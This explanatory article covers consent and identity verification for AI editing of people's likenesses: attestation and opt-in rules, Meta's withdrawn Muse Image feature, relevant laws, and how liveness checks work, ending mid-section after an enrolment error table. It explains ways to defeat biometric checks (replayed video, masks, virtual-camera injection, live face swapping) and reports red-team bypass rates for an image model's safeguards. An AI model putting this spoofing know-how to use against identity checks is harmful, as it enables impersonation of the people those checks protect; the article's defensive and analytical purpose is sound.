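# Likeness consent and identity verification for editing photos of oneself with AI

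## How a service can let people edit only their own face

Likeness consent is a person's permission for AI image and video tools to depict them. Identity verification is how a service checks whether the person giving permission is the person in the picture. Some services combine the two into an own-face rule, which lets account holders edit photos of themselves and blocks edits of anyone else who has not given permission. Companies have built the components of such a rule mostly for video and avatars (reusable digital doubles of a user), and less often for editing existing photos.

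A likeness is a person's recognisable appearance and, in some services, their voice. The subject is the person shown in a photo, and the uploader is the account holder who gives the photo to the editing service. The subject and uploader are often the same person, and nearly all the difficulty arises when they are different people.

### What the editor receives

*Instruction-based Image Editing* (Zang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the task as transforming a source image into an edited one according to a written instruction. Many editors do this with a diffusion model. An encoder compresses pictures into numbers. During training, developers add random noise to those numbers, and a network learns to predict the noise using a text description as a guide. To edit a photo, the network removes noise step by step, guided by the instruction and the original photo, and a decoder turns the result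 into pixels. Other editors are autoregressive, meaning they produce a picture piece by piece and predict each piece from the ones before it. Some recent systems combine both methods.

The model receives a picture and a sentence, and neither reliably shows who is in the picture or who is typing. A student who wants a better background for her own selfie and a student who wants to put a classmate somewhere humiliating both send a face and ask for a new background. The basic edits that Zang and colleagues list include retouching a portrait, changing a person's pose, and cutting a person out of a scene with the identity intact. These are ordinary edits to want for a photo of oneself, but they work just as well on a photo of somebody else.

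Editors that better preserve a person's likeness are more useful for selfies, but they also make fakes more believable. Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026) found that OpenAI's September release did a "much better job preserving the likeness of people and pets" than its predecessor. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* acknowledges that the added realism could, without safeguards, allow more convincing deepfakes.

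Someone who uploads another person's photo may not mean any harm. Marie Claire's *AI Edited My Face Without Asking* describes how the writer's boyfriend uploaded a photo of her and asked for a dalmatian on a leash, which she had joked about. The edited photo included the dog, but it also gave her straighter teeth, higher cheekbones and smoother skin, which neither of them had asked for.

### Four things to do with an uploaded face

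The bluntest option is to refuse images of all real people. ByteDance did this in February 2026, when its Chinese app Jimeng stopped accepting realistic photos and videos of people as references for the video model Seedance 2.0. TechNode reports that the change followed a test in which the model produced a near copy of a man's voice from only a photo of his face. Under such a rule, the service doesn't have to identify anyone, but it needs software to distinguish real people from invented ones, and that software makes mistakes. APIYI, which resells access to the model, warns customers that a realistic AI-generated character may still be treated as a possible real person. When Google restricted face edits in 2023, the trade news site Biometric Update noted that a service must detect a face to block edits of it, which could be a legal problem in US states that require consent for biometric analysis.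 The rule also prevents people from editing photos of themselves.

A service can instead accept an attestation, which is the uploader's unchecked statement that the subject has consented. According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), users of its video app Sora could turn photos of family and friends into video after attesting that the people in them had agreed. Google uses a similar but weaker measure for still photos. In its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), which covers its AI assistant, it asks users to get permission before using other people's faces and to edit only content they have the rights to. YouTube asks for much the same in *Create content for Shorts using AI-generated features*, for a tool that animates a full-body photo. Relying on the uploader's word requires no identity check and excludes no honest user, but it does very little to stop someone who is willing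 to lie.

A service can also allow the face and restrict the kind of edit. In ChatGPT Images 2.5, which edits still pictures, one model screens the request. Another checks the uploaded picture together with the instruction, then checks the finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. With the main model, 1.09% of those prompts resulted in a forbidden image reaching the user, compared with 1.64% for the previous version, but the difference was not statistically significant. For sexual content, the figure was 0.52%. OpenAI doesn't report a separate figure for compromising depictions of real people. It groups them with religious satire and several other things, and the figure for that category was 1.64%. Because automated graders assigned the labels and the prompts were deliberately hostile, these figures are not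 failure rates for everyday use.

They also do not measure consent. The system card describes no step that compares the face in the photo with the account holder's. If a user edits a photo to give a stranger a new haircut, the edit breaks no content policy and would presumably go through whether or not the stranger had agreed.

The remaining course is to verify who the subject is. When ByteDance introduced its ban, its apps Jimeng and Doubao also began requiring users to record their own image and voice live before creating a digital avatar. The company also lets real people appear in Seedance videos once they have passed a liveness check. Google verifies the people behind Gemini avatars, which work in both still images and video. A service can also combine the four courses. Sora had a feature for a user's own recorded likeness (first called "cameo", later "characters"), and OpenAI placed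 stricter limits on photos uploaded under an attestation than on these recorded likenesses. This seems a sensible way to combine them, because it allows people to do less when the company knows less about consent.

### The verified route, with one user

Ruth is an invented user of an invented photo editor that enforces an own-face rule from start to finish. The editor's parts all exist, but in different products. The recording and sharing come from Google's avatars. The comparison of later uploads comes from the Seedance route, documented in *Seedance 2.0 Real Human*, ComfyUI's guide for users of its workflow software.

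Ruth starts with enrolment, the first recording of her face, which the service will compare with later uploads. She holds her phone at eye level and follows the prompts. Under the rules in Google's *Create and use an avatar in Gemini Apps*, she may keep her glasses on but must take off hats and sunglasses, and no other people or pictures of faces can be behind her. The reporter in Android Authority's *Google's wild Gemini tool that creates a talking, moving AI clone* had to move from side to side and read random numbers aloud. During the recording, the service runs a liveness check, which tests whether a live person is in front of the camera rather than a photo, mask or synthetic video. ByteDance's version takes less than a minute.

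A recognition model then turns the recording into a face template, which is a list of numbers that software can use to compare faces. Lists from two pictures of Ruth should be more alike than lists from pictures of two different people. Meta calls these templates "embeddings", and *How are we using facial recognition technology to protect you from scams* describes how the company makes them from users' profile photos and compares them with faces in suspected scam adverts. Ruth's editor stores her template with her account. In ComfyUI, the user gets a "Group ID" that stands for the verified person and an "Asset ID" for each approved picture.

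A week later Ruth uploads a beach photo and asks for mountains behind her. The service finds the face, computes a new template and compares it with the stored one. The two are close enough, so the service allows the edit, subject to any content limits it has. She does not have to repeat the liveness check. ByteDance also skips the check when a new picture matches the person it verified the first time.

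Then she tries a photo of a classmate. The editor rejects it because the classmate's face template is too far from hers. But to compare the two, the editor had to compute a template for the classmate, who never enrolled and doesn't know about it. Meta has the same problem with bystanders in the pictures it scans, and it deletes their embeddings after the comparison, according to its *How we are using facial recognition technology on images to keep people*.

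Ruth's friend Colin wants to put her in a birthday card. She enters his email address, he accepts, and she sets an end date for his access. When he asks for a picture with Ruth in it, the service checks her permission, regardless of what Colin looks like. If she later removes him, he can make no new pictures of her, but the old ones remain. Google says its own avatars have the same limit. When a user deletes their enrolment, Google promises in *Create, use & manage your avatar* to remove the recordings from its systems, but content the user has already published stays up. An avatar made in YouTube has its own recording, which the owner has to delete separately.

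Ruth's editor is stricter than Gemini about uploaded photos. Google's instructions for Gemini describe enrolment and permissions, but not any comparison between an ordinary uploaded photo and the enrolled face. A user who has no permission to use Ruth's avatar can instead attach a photo of her and get much the same result without verification. In that case, the consent safeguard is the request in the privacy notice.

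### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Ruth's editor had to establish four things: whether someone was there, whether it was the same face, who that person was, and whether he or she had agreed. Each needs its own check, but the checks are easy to confuse because one short recording can serve several of them. Google's *Take, manage & use a selfie video* lists three uses for such a clip: getting back into a locked account, showing that the user is a real person, and making an avatar.

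A liveness check is meant to ensure that a real person is providing the face data in real time, according to Yoti (2026), a company that sells these checks. It does not establish who that person is. When a bank opens an account for a new customer, Yoti therefore also checks the identity document and compares its photo with the customer's face. Without the liveness check, a thief with a stolen document and a picture of its owner might get through.

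Face matching compares the face in a photo with one enrolled face to check whether they belong to the same person. If Ruth has enrolled her face, a match shows that she is in the photo, but not that she uploaded it. Somebody who picks up her unlocked phone could edit every picture of her on it, because each one would match.

A service needs an outside record to learn a person's legal name. YouTube asks for a government ID and a short face video from people who enrol in likeness detection, and the check can take up to five days. The system finds published videos that may use an enrolled person's face. TikTok has a similar tool and sends its users to an outside company, Jumio, according to Biometric Update's *TikTok taps Jumio for biometric verification in AI likeness detection rollout*. A service that only lets people edit their own face can do without such a record. Ruth could have enrolled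 under a nickname, since the editor only has to check that the face in the photo is the face on the account. Google says that it does not use avatar recordings to identify anyone, but that it may use them to verify that a real person is giving permission for an avatar of themselves.

Agreement has to come from something the subject does, and identifying the subject is not enough. Meta found this in July 2026 with Muse Image, which let people generate pictures of anyone with a public Instagram account by tagging them. According to Gupta's *Your face needs a smoke alarm*, users objected that posting in public is not consent to AI generation. A less obvious version of the same issue arises in Google Photos. Android Authority's *Image generation with Gemini and Nano Banana may be about to feel* (2026) describes an opt-in feature that lets Gemini draw on labelled pictures of a subscriber's loved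 ones, but a label with a relative's name does not show that the relative agreed. Agreement also covers only certain edits. When Ruth enrolled, she agreed to edits she made herself, so Colin needed separate permission.

### Main events, September 2025 to November 2026

- September 2025: YouTube outlines its likeness detection, according to Social Media Today's *YouTube expands likeness detection to all users over 18*.
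- February 2026: ByteDance bars photos of real people as references for Seedance 2.0.
- March 2026: OpenAI sets out Sora's attestation rule for photos of other people.
- April 2026: YouTube launches avatars that start from a "live selfie", as PetaPixel's *YouTube Shorts Now Lets Creators Clone Themselves in Videos* (2026) reports.
- April 2026: ComfyUI offers ByteDance's verified route for real people.
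- 26 April 2026: OpenAI closes Sora.
- May 2026: YouTube opens likeness detection to all adult users, by the dating in Music Business Worldwide's *TikTok is testing an opt-in ‘Likeness Detection’ tool that lets US creators*.
- June 2026: Google extends Gemini avatars to more of its paying subscribers.
- July 2026: Meta withdraws Muse Image within three days of launching it.
- September 2026: OpenAI releases ChatGPT Images 2.5.
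- 29 October 2026: Google announces avatar sharing for images and videos, as ETV Bharat's *Google Gemini Personal Avatars* (2026) reports.
- 19 November 2026: TikTok announces a worldwide rollout of likeness detection, according to Báo Gia Lai's *TikTok phát triển công cụ phát hiện deepfake, tăng cường bảo vệ*.

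## Whose consent counts, and how services ask for it

Consent to an AI edit is the subject's agreement that a particular person may make particular pictures of them. It has four parts: who gives it, what it covers, what the person giving it knows, and whether they can take it back. Ruth gave Colin her consent herself, and it covered the pictures he made before an end date. She knew which tool he was using, and she could take her consent back at any time by removing him.

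Most disputes start when part of the consent is missing. Services deal with the uploader, so they often get consent from someone other than the person in the photo. Even when that person does consent, agreeing to one use doesn't mean agreeing to another. A woman might be glad for strangers to see her holiday photo, mind if a company trained a model on it, and mind much more if one of those strangers put her in a new scene. Commentators sometimes confuse the last two uses. *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026), by the law firm CMS, describes the complaint against Muse Image as one about training an image generator, but the disputed feature used a chosen person's photos to make a new picture of that person on request.

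Before the edit, the subject needs some idea of what the tool can do. Afterwards, they need to find out that someone has used it, because they can't object to a picture they don't know about. Withdrawing consent usually affects only future uses, as with Colin's birthday card.

### Copyright and public posting are separate questions

A person can own a photo without having the consent of the people in it. Copyright in a photo usually belongs to the photographer, according to a guide to English law on the legal site Mondaq, and the person shown can rarely bring a copyright claim. If Colin takes Ruth's portrait, she can't use copyright to stop him editing it. If she takes a selfie, she is both photographer and subject, which may be why people confuse ownership with consent. A user can truthfully tell an editing service that he owns a photo even if the people in it haven't consented.

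Posting a photo publicly lets other people see it. The Muse Image dispute was about whether posting also lets them make new pictures of the person in the photo.

### Opt-out: the three days of Muse Image

An opt-out service treats people as having consented until they object. Meta tried this with still images in Muse Image, the first image generation model from its Superintelligence Labs, launched on 7 July 2026. A user could type the @ name of a public Instagram account into a prompt, and Meta AI would use that account's photos to put the person in a picture. According to Tubefilter's *Meta’s latest feature uses Instagram content for AI fodder* (2026), Meta suggested using the feature for event invitations and mock-ups of joint creative projects. The user needed no connection to the subject, and Proton (2026), a privacy company that sells a rival image generator, notes that reporters made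 pictures of people they had never followed or interacted with.

Meta left out private accounts and those of users under 18, but included all other accounts from the start. Users had two switches, one for Reels and one for posts and the profile photo, and Android Authority's *Got a public Instagram account?* (2026) found both on by default. The switches were under "Sharing and reuse" in the settings menu, which users opened from their profile. Proton warned that the switches looked nearly the same on and off, so it was easy to leave one on by mistake.

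Meta did not tell people when someone used their photos, as it stated on its support page. Turning the switches off blocked new pictures but left existing ones in place. In terms of the four parts, the subject had not given consent, might not know about the use, and could withdraw only from future uses. Many people seem to have learned of the setting from others. For instance, the actor Hannah Einbinder told her Instagram followers that Meta had turned it on automatically and urged them to turn it off.

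The main objectors wanted opt-in consent, for somewhat different reasons. On the Thursday, SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, told its members and all other Instagram users to opt out. It said that anything short of "a clear and conspicuous opt-in" was unacceptable, according to Bueno Rebolledo and Dey in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*. Creative Artists Agency (CAA), which represents performers whose faces are partly commercial assets, went further in a statement quoted in Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent*. It wanted documented consent before any third party used a person's name, image, likeness or voice, and the ability for artists to set terms, monitor use and prevent false endorsements.

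The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, raised an objection that applies to everybody. *Meta’s Muse Image Faces Backlash Over Instagram Consent* (Ticong, 2026) reports that EFF activist Thorin Klosowski told The Guardian the setting "should absolutely be opt-in", because people who posted photos years ago could not have expected an image generator to use them. Electronic Frontiers Australia, a separate organisation, accused Meta of taking advantage of user inertia by hiding the opt-out behind layers of settings.

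Meta at first defended the tool, saying it had built in protections against violent, sexual and defamatory pictures of real people, and that adults could opt out "with just a couple clicks". The built-in protections limited what a picture could show, but they didn't help people who didn't want to be in a stranger's picture at all.

Meta removed the feature on Friday 10 July. In a note added to *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), the company said it had meant to provide a useful creative tool and give people control over whether others could reference their public content, but had "heard the feedback that this feature missed the mark". Meta did not concede in the note that people should have been asked first, or mention the pictures users had already made. SAG-AFTRA welcomed the decision as "the responsible thing to do".

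The withdrawal covered only the tagging. Muse Image still edits photos that users upload, and Meta's announcement doesn't mention asking users who is in them. Someone can still save a stranger's photo from a public profile and upload it.

### Does posting a photo publicly permit AI reuse?

A reasonable defence of Meta has four premises. The account holder chose to make the photo public. By using Instagram, they gave Meta a licence to modify it. Anyone could already save the photo and edit it elsewhere, so the feature allowed nothing new. People who minded could switch the feature off. If all four hold, the subject has in effect given permission.

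The appeal to the account holder's choice is weak because the account holder may not be the person in the photo. People post pictures of their friends, their children and whoever was standing behind them. At most, the argument covers photos people have posted of themselves, and even those who were happy for anyone to see their photos did not choose how the photos would be used.

The licence is the strongest part of the defence. Times Leader's *Meta abandons its AI-generating tool, but public-safety guardrails are needed*, a commentary critical of Meta, quotes Instagram's terms, which let the company modify users' content and create "derivative works" from it, and concludes that Meta in essence acted within its rights. That may be correct about copyright. But users can license only the rights they hold, and a user who posts a photo of a friend can't waive the friend's objection to being depicted.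 The terms are also fairly weak evidence of what users knew. Many users overlook them, as the commentary says, and it may have been unclear until July how Meta would use its licence.

The commentary also argues that the feature was nothing new, because people have long been able to download pictures and alter them in Photoshop, which nobody proposes to regulate. Meta made the process easier. The usual reply is that ease changes how often something happens. Forgeries would have been rare when each took skill and an evening, but they need not be when each takes a single typed sentence. This seems right to me about harm, but a simpler answer on consent is that strangers' having always been able to misuse a photo does not show that anyone agreed to it.

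Not opting out is weak evidence of consent when people don't know they have the choice. Meta didn't notify the people whose photos were used, and the opt-out settings were several menus deep. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen told Common Dreams that if posting a public photo is enough to let others repurpose a face, "then very little remains off limits".

Even if Meta had a contractual right to use the photos, the defence doesn't establish that the people in them had agreed.

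### Attestation: Sora's rule for family and friends

A service that uses an attestation asks the uploader, rather than the people pictured, to confirm consent. OpenAI adopted this approach on 23 March 2026 for Sora videos made from photos of family and friends. It required uploaders to attest that the people featured had consented and, separately, that the uploader had the rights to upload the media. Many services don't separate consent from copyright in this way.

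The announcement describes no step for contacting the people in the photo. A subject whose cousin falsely ticked the box might never learn of the video and so be unable to withdraw from it. By contrast, people who had enrolled their own likeness in Sora could see every video that included them, even other users' drafts, and delete any they disliked.

OpenAI partly compensated for this with tighter limits on uploaded photos, which were stricter still when the photo showed a child or someone who looked young. Shared videos always carried a watermark, and OpenAI kept internal search tools that could trace a video back to Sora. These measures reduce the damage from a false attestation and make it easier to find the person responsible, but they don't make the attestation more likely to be true.

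The rule is hard to judge because the announcement includes no figures on false attestations and OpenAI closed Sora about five weeks later. The rule covered still photos only as source material for videos.

### Opt-in, and what it needs to work

Under an opt-in, nobody may use a likeness until the subject actively allows it. Of the three methods, only this one requires the subject's own agreement. Sora's enrolled likenesses worked this way for video, and Google's avatars do for video and still images.

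An opt-in policy rightly leaves the decision to the person whose likeness is used, but the software has to enforce it. In October 2025, OpenAI already had an opt-in policy for the voice and likeness of living people, but Sora still let users make videos of the actor Bryan Cranston, who had not opted in. MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025) reports that OpenAI then issued a joint statement with Cranston, SAG-AFTRA and several talent agencies about protecting voices and likenesses.

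Opting in also takes effort that some subjects can't or won't make. Suppose Colin wants to put his grandmother's picture on a birthday card. She would be delighted, but she has no smartphone or account, so an opt-in system would block the edit. An attestation would let him proceed, and it would be truthful. This is the best argument for keeping attestations for mild edits, even though they don't stop people who lie.

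### What photo editors ask for now

ChatGPT's consent rule is in its terms of use. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version effective from 20 November 2026, forbids using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". An image breaks this rule only if the person hasn't consented and viewers could mistake it for a real one. A realistic picture of a man drunk at a wedding he never attended would break it if he hadn't agreed to the picture. An obvious cartoon of him probably would not, although it could still break the separate bans on harassment and defamation. Giving a stranger a new haircut in a photo is a less clear case, because it might break the policy if the user passed the result off as genuine.

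ChatGPT does not ask about consent when a user uploads a photo. OpenAI's help page, *Images in ChatGPT*, tells users to upload an existing image and describe the change they want, but does not mention asking the subject. Some teenagers may see a reminder before uploading, but it concerns their own sensitive information. On its Academy site, OpenAI advises people who make pictures of real people to get permission to use their likeness. This advice is broader than the policy, which exempts pictures that nobody would mistake for real, but it is only advice, whereas users who break the policy may lose access.

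Google takes a similar approach in Gemini, where the consent safeguard for ordinary uploads is the request in its privacy notice. Grok, on X, has drawn a complaint closer to the one against Muse Image. Proton lists Grok's image generation among features that companies turned on by default and users discovered mainly through the backlash.

For ordinary still photos, ChatGPT and Gemini both rely on the uploader to know the rule and follow it. This is weaker than Sora's attestation, which required the uploader to make a statement about the people in a particular photo. A user who has never read either editor's terms can change a friend's face without having to think about whether the friend would mind.

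### Laws that depend on the subject's consent

American federal law is strictest about sexual images. The Take It Down Act, signed in 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-made ones. The law applies to publication, so it doesn't require an editing service to ask about consent when a user uploads a photo. The Times Leader commentary argues that the reaction to Muse Image shows that people also care about consent outside sexual contexts. The NO FAKES Act, a pending federal bill, would create a broader right over one's voice and visual likeness.

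China regulates the editing itself through its rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for AI-generated and AI-altered media, which have applied since January 2023. A provider that offers tools for editing faces or voices must prompt its users to notify the person concerned and obtain that person's separate consent. Agreeing to general terms of service does not count as separate consent. The rule covers still images as well as video. It gives the person depicted a stronger claim than they would have in the United States or Britain, but the provider's own duty is to prompt the user, and it could presumably do this with something like an attestation.

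The European Union has amended its AI Act to ban AI-generated intimate imagery and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The amendment entered into force in July 2026, and the bans are due to apply from 2 December 2026. Like the American law, they don't cover non-intimate edits such as an unwanted birthday card.

English law has no general right to one's own image. A celebrity can sue for "passing off", but must show commercial goodwill, a misrepresentation that could deceive the public, and damage. This does little for an ordinary person whose face ends up in a degrading picture that advertises nothing. Data protection law may help, because an editor that processes a photo of an identifiable person needs a lawful basis. That basis can be consent, but it can also be the company's legitimate interests if they outweigh the subject's, and the remedies usually come after the picture exists.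 Stricter rules apply to biometric data. The British government acknowledged in March 2026 that most people lack meaningful control over their image and voice, and said it would consider a new personality right. The consultation it planned for the summer had not opened when Mondaq published its guide. Germany has recognised personality rights since the 1950s, and Denmark has proposed giving people more protection through its copyright law.

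### Hard cases

It seems more sensible to require consent only when an edit changes or reuses someone's likeness than to require it from every recognisable person for every edit. Under the stricter rule, if Ruth uploaded a photo of herself with three friends and asked for a bluer sky, she would need permission from all three. Even under the narrower rule, the service would have to check that her friends' faces came out unchanged, because AI editors sometimes change faces when asked to edit something else, as the Marie Claire writer found.

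The need for consent is less clear when an edit removes someone. Meta advertises Muse Image as a way to erase a photobomber, and few people would insist on the photobomber's consent. But a colleague might reasonably object to being erased from a picture of a prize-winning team, even though the operation is the same. It depends on how the picture is used, which the software can't reliably judge from the photo.

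A dead grandparent can't give or withdraw consent, so someone else has to decide, and it isn't obvious who. A rule that let people edit only their own faces, without exceptions, would forbid restoring old family photos, which Meta offers to do with one tap. For historical figures, OpenAI has maintained that there are "strong free speech interests" in letting users depict them if their estates agree, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI puts more guardrails on celebrity likenesses after Cranston leads pushback*. The families of Robin Williams, George Carlin and Martin Luther King Jr. had all complained about Sora, with King's daughter Bernice asking people to "Please stop."

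A dead grandmother usually has no estate to handle requests for her likeness, and her descendants may disagree about them. Her family can agree to an edit but can't consent for her, so a cautious service might distinguish between repairing a picture of her and inventing a new one. Removing a crease from her wedding photo shows her as she chose to appear, while making her speak at a grandchild's wedding attributes to her something she never did.

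A parent normally decides for a child, but the uploader may not be the parent. A guest at a birthday party, for example, may have photos of other people's children. Muse Image excluded accounts that belonged to minors, but Ticong points out that Meta didn't explain what would happen to a child who appeared in an adult's public post. OpenAI's stricter limits on Sora photos of children avoided part of the problem because they restricted the edit regardless of who claimed to have consented. That is probably the right approach when the service can't tell who the parent is, but it doesn't settle what happens when the child turns eighteen and dislikes what the parent allowed. If consent includes the power to withdraw it, that power should pass to the child at some point, and a service would need a way to transfer it.

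The last case is a partner who agrees under pressure. Suppose Ruth's boyfriend wants permission to make pictures of her and threatens to leave if she refuses. She records her own face, reads the explanation, approves his account and knows how to remove him. All four parts of the definition are present, yet most people would say she hasn't really consented. The definition needs a fifth part, that the subject agrees freely. The Take It Down Act includes this in its definition of consent as an affirmative, conscious and voluntary authorisation, free from force, fraud, duress, misrepresentation or coercion.

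No check on Ruth's face would reveal the threat, because she is a live person, is who she claims to be, and did press the button. A service could make it easier for her to change her mind later by letting her see what he makes, as Sora did for enrolled users, and letting her end his access without notifying him. Even that may not be enough if he knows her passcode and looks through her phone.

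## How a liveness check works and what it proves

When Ruth enrolled, her editor had to determine from a short video whether a living person had been in front of the phone. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) divides such checks into active and passive. An active check makes the user do something in real time, such as blink or turn their head. A passive check examines an image or video that the user has already taken. A service can run both on the same recording.

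### Active checks and why the challenge is random

In an active check, the service picks an instruction, the app displays it and the camera records the response. Software tracks points such as the corners of the eyes and the tip of the nose from frame to frame. When a real head turns, the nose moves towards one edge of the face and the far cheek disappears, whereas turning a flat photo squeezes all the points together in the same proportion. The software then decides whether the right movement happened at the right time. It should also confirm that the same face stayed in view throughout, because otherwise an attacker could make the movements themselves and then hold up a picture of the person they are impersonating.

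Besides head turns, *Deep convolutional neural networks for face and iris presentation attack detection* (2020) lists blinking one eye and following a target with the eyes as options. If the user has to read numbers aloud, the software can check that the speech matches the numbers on the screen and that the lip movements match the sound.

If a liveness check asked every user to turn their head left and then right, a thief with one video of a user doing this could replay it to pass. If the service instead asks for four random digits, there are 10,000 possible sequences, so an old recording of one sequence has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching. Five random head turns to the left or right give much less protection, because there are only 32 possible sequences.

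A random challenge also limits the time an attacker has to prepare a response. *Face Flashing* (2018) proposes a check that shines random light on the user's face and examines the reflections. Its designers accept that an attacker might be able to forge a perfect response, but argue that he couldn't do it quickly enough. A slower challenge, such as a head turn, puts less time pressure on the attacker. *Virtual camera detection* (Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues, 2025) describes impostors who use software to put the genuine user's face over their own in real time. These impostors can turn their heads when the app tells them to.

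### What passive checks look for

Active checks may catch more attacks, but they are less convenient for users. A passive check doesn't require the user to perform an action, and it can use several signals.

Most face recognition systems have only an ordinary colour camera, so texture was a natural starting point for detecting fakes, according to *Learning Deep Models for Face Anti-Spoofing* (2018). Paper has a grain, and a screen has a grid of pixels that can produce ripples when a camera films it. These traces help to rule out prints and screens, although better ones leave fainter traces.

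Checking depth helps rule out anything flat. A nose is closer to the camera than an ear, and a phone can measure the difference if it has a pair of lenses or projects a pattern of light onto the face. With an ordinary camera, the software has to estimate depth from the picture. Depth does little to expose a good mask, because its nose and ears are in the right places.

Reflections can also reveal a print or a screen, because a face's uneven shape scatters light irregularly. This works badly in a dim room, so it helps if the check supplies its own light, as *Face Flashing* does.

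Motion between frames helps rule out a still photo, since people blink and sway slightly even when they try to hold still. Motion is weaker evidence against a replayed video, because the person in it also blinks and sways.

A pulse can also indicate a live face, because each heartbeat slightly changes the colour of the skin and software can sometimes recover the rhythm from video. One method described in *Learning Deep Models for Face Anti-Spoofing* looks for this rhythm in three regions of the face and two outside it, to detect printed photos and replayed videos. The outside regions presumably help the software discount flickering light, which would affect both the face and the background. *A Survey On Anti-Spoofing Methods For Face Recognition with RGB Cameras* (2020) lists work that uses the pulse to detect 3D masks, which hide the skin.

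The software typically turns its signals into a score and accepts the recording if the score passes a threshold. *A-Live* (2026), which proposes a check based on tiny muscle movements, describes appearance-based methods as cheap and easy to deploy but vulnerable to high-quality forgeries and changes in the surroundings. Models trained only to sort faces into real and fake also tend to do worse on images from a different collection, perhaps because they have learned details specific to their training images, such as the look of fakes printed on one laboratory's printer.

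### The Gemini avatar recording

The recording behind Google's avatars, which work in still images as well as videos, includes the usual steps of an active check.

According to Google, a user who starts on a computer scans a QR code to continue on a phone or tablet. In Android Authority's *I just used Gemini Avatar to make an AI clone of myself* (2026), the reporter agreed to the terms, gave the app access to his camera and microphone, and read several series of numbers aloud. He then looked straight into the camera and turned his head right and left. The process took a couple of minutes. Google also tells users to return their head to the centre after a turn and to record in a quiet place with no other voices.

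These instructions make sense for a liveness check, but also for making a good avatar. The head turns show Google the sides of the face, and the numbers give it a sample of the voice. In an earlier report, Android Authority described the numbers and movements as a way to map the user's face and voice, and did not mention fraud.

Google says it may also use the recording to check for a real person's permission, and its *Create, use & manage your avatar* adds that human reviewers help with safety and security. It does not explain whether software compares the spoken numbers with those on the screen, whether a passive check also runs, when a reviewer looks at a recording, or how often the process makes mistakes.

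Google also requires the account owner to complete the recording in person. Google's *Create, use & manage your avatar on YouTube* has the same rule for the "live selfie". To enforce it, Google would need to compare the recording with something that shows what the owner looks like, and its instructions don't mention any such comparison.

Google's *Take, manage & use a selfie video* describes a liveness check for account recovery. A user who can't sign in records a short video while performing an action, such as turning their head. Google then compares the face with a video the user saved earlier. If Colin picked up Ruth's unlocked phone and recorded an avatar of himself, he would break Google's rule, but nothing in the published steps for avatars would clearly stop him.

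### Attacks in front of the camera and behind it

In a presentation attack, someone shows the camera something false, such as a printed photo, a screen or a mask. In an injection attack, someone feeds false video into the software in place of the camera's signal. A common tool for this is a virtual camera, a program that other software treats as a camera but that can play any video. Virtual cameras also have legitimate uses, such as streaming.

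A check built to catch presentation attacks can miss injected video because many of the signs it detects come from filming a fake object, such as a printed photo or a screen. If an attacker feeds a synthetic video of Ruth straight into the app, there is no paper grain or pixel grid to find. The video may have other flaws, but the software must be trained to detect them. A random challenge may not help either if the attacker is swapping faces in real time.

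A liveness check still makes injection harder. *Identity Proofing Requirements*, from the American standards agency NIST, points out that an attacker has to get the forged video into the system and also make it pass as live. NIST considers this insufficient, so it also requires the identity services it covers to look for signs that the video did not come from a real camera, such as a virtual camera or a tampered device.

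One way to detect a virtual camera is to test how the camera responds to requests, without analyzing the face. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues have the browser request a series of settings, some of them unusual, such as a picture 11 or 1,001 pixels high, and record what the camera delivers and how long it takes. A physical camera usually needs time to adjust its hardware, while a virtual one changes only software. In one pair of sessions on the same operating system and browser, the real camera took more than fifty times as long to switch to a height of 240 pixels. No single setting identifies every virtual camera, so the researchers trained a model on the combined results.

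Recording on a phone doesn't remove the risk. Of the 2,812 attack sessions in their data, 1,066 came from browsers on Android.

Better liveness checks may encourage injection. In Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*, Kévin Carta of the testing company CLR Labs explains that the best systems easily recognise a screen held up to the camera, so attackers have a reason to bypass the camera. Injection is also easier to repeat, because a program can send manipulated video over and over, while someone with a mask has to sit in front of a phone for every attempt.

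### The standards

The main international standard for presentation attacks is ISO/IEC 30107-3, *Biometric presentation attack detection* (second edition, 2023). It defines the error rates and sets out how laboratories should test a system and report the results, but it does not set a pass mark. A company that advertises a test "to ISO 30107-3" therefore tells customers little unless it also gives the results.

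NIST requires that fewer than 7% of impostor attacks get through in tests that follow the ISO standard. This figure covers the whole system, including the comparison of faces, so an attack that passes the liveness check may still fail because the face doesn't match. A service that enrols a new face with nothing to compare it with has only the liveness check. NIST wrote the rule for identity services, and it does not apply to a photo editor that only checks whose face is being edited.

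The ISO standard covers only attacks at the camera, not injection. Europe acted first to fill this gap. CEN, a European standards body, approved a technical specification, CEN/TS 18099, in October 2024, according to iTeh Standards' *Biometric data injection attack detection*. The specification describes how to test defences against injection and how to rate attacks by the time, expertise and equipment they need. Its approval is provisional for three years, and after two years CEN's members are due to comment on whether to make it a full European standard.

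ISO and IEC are basing an international standard, 25456, on the European specification. ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* still listed it as a working draft in June 2026, and Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) gives 2027 as the planned publication date. iBeta, a testing laboratory, began offering tests against the European specification in June 2026. Another European standard, ETSI EN 119 461, already requires injection testing for identity checks that follow it, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*.

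### A million enrolments

A liveness check has two basic error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks it accepts, and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of honest users it rejects. A stricter threshold normally lowers the APCER and raises the BPCER.

Suppose a million people try to enrol in a photo editor, and 1,000 of them are attackers. Everyone gets one try at the liveness check, which wrongly accepts 5% of attacks (its APCER) and wrongly rejects 2% of genuine attempts (its BPCER).

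| | Accepted | Refused | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Honest users | 979,020 | 19,980 | 999,000 |
| Attackers | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Everyone | 979,070 | 20,930 | 1,000,000 |

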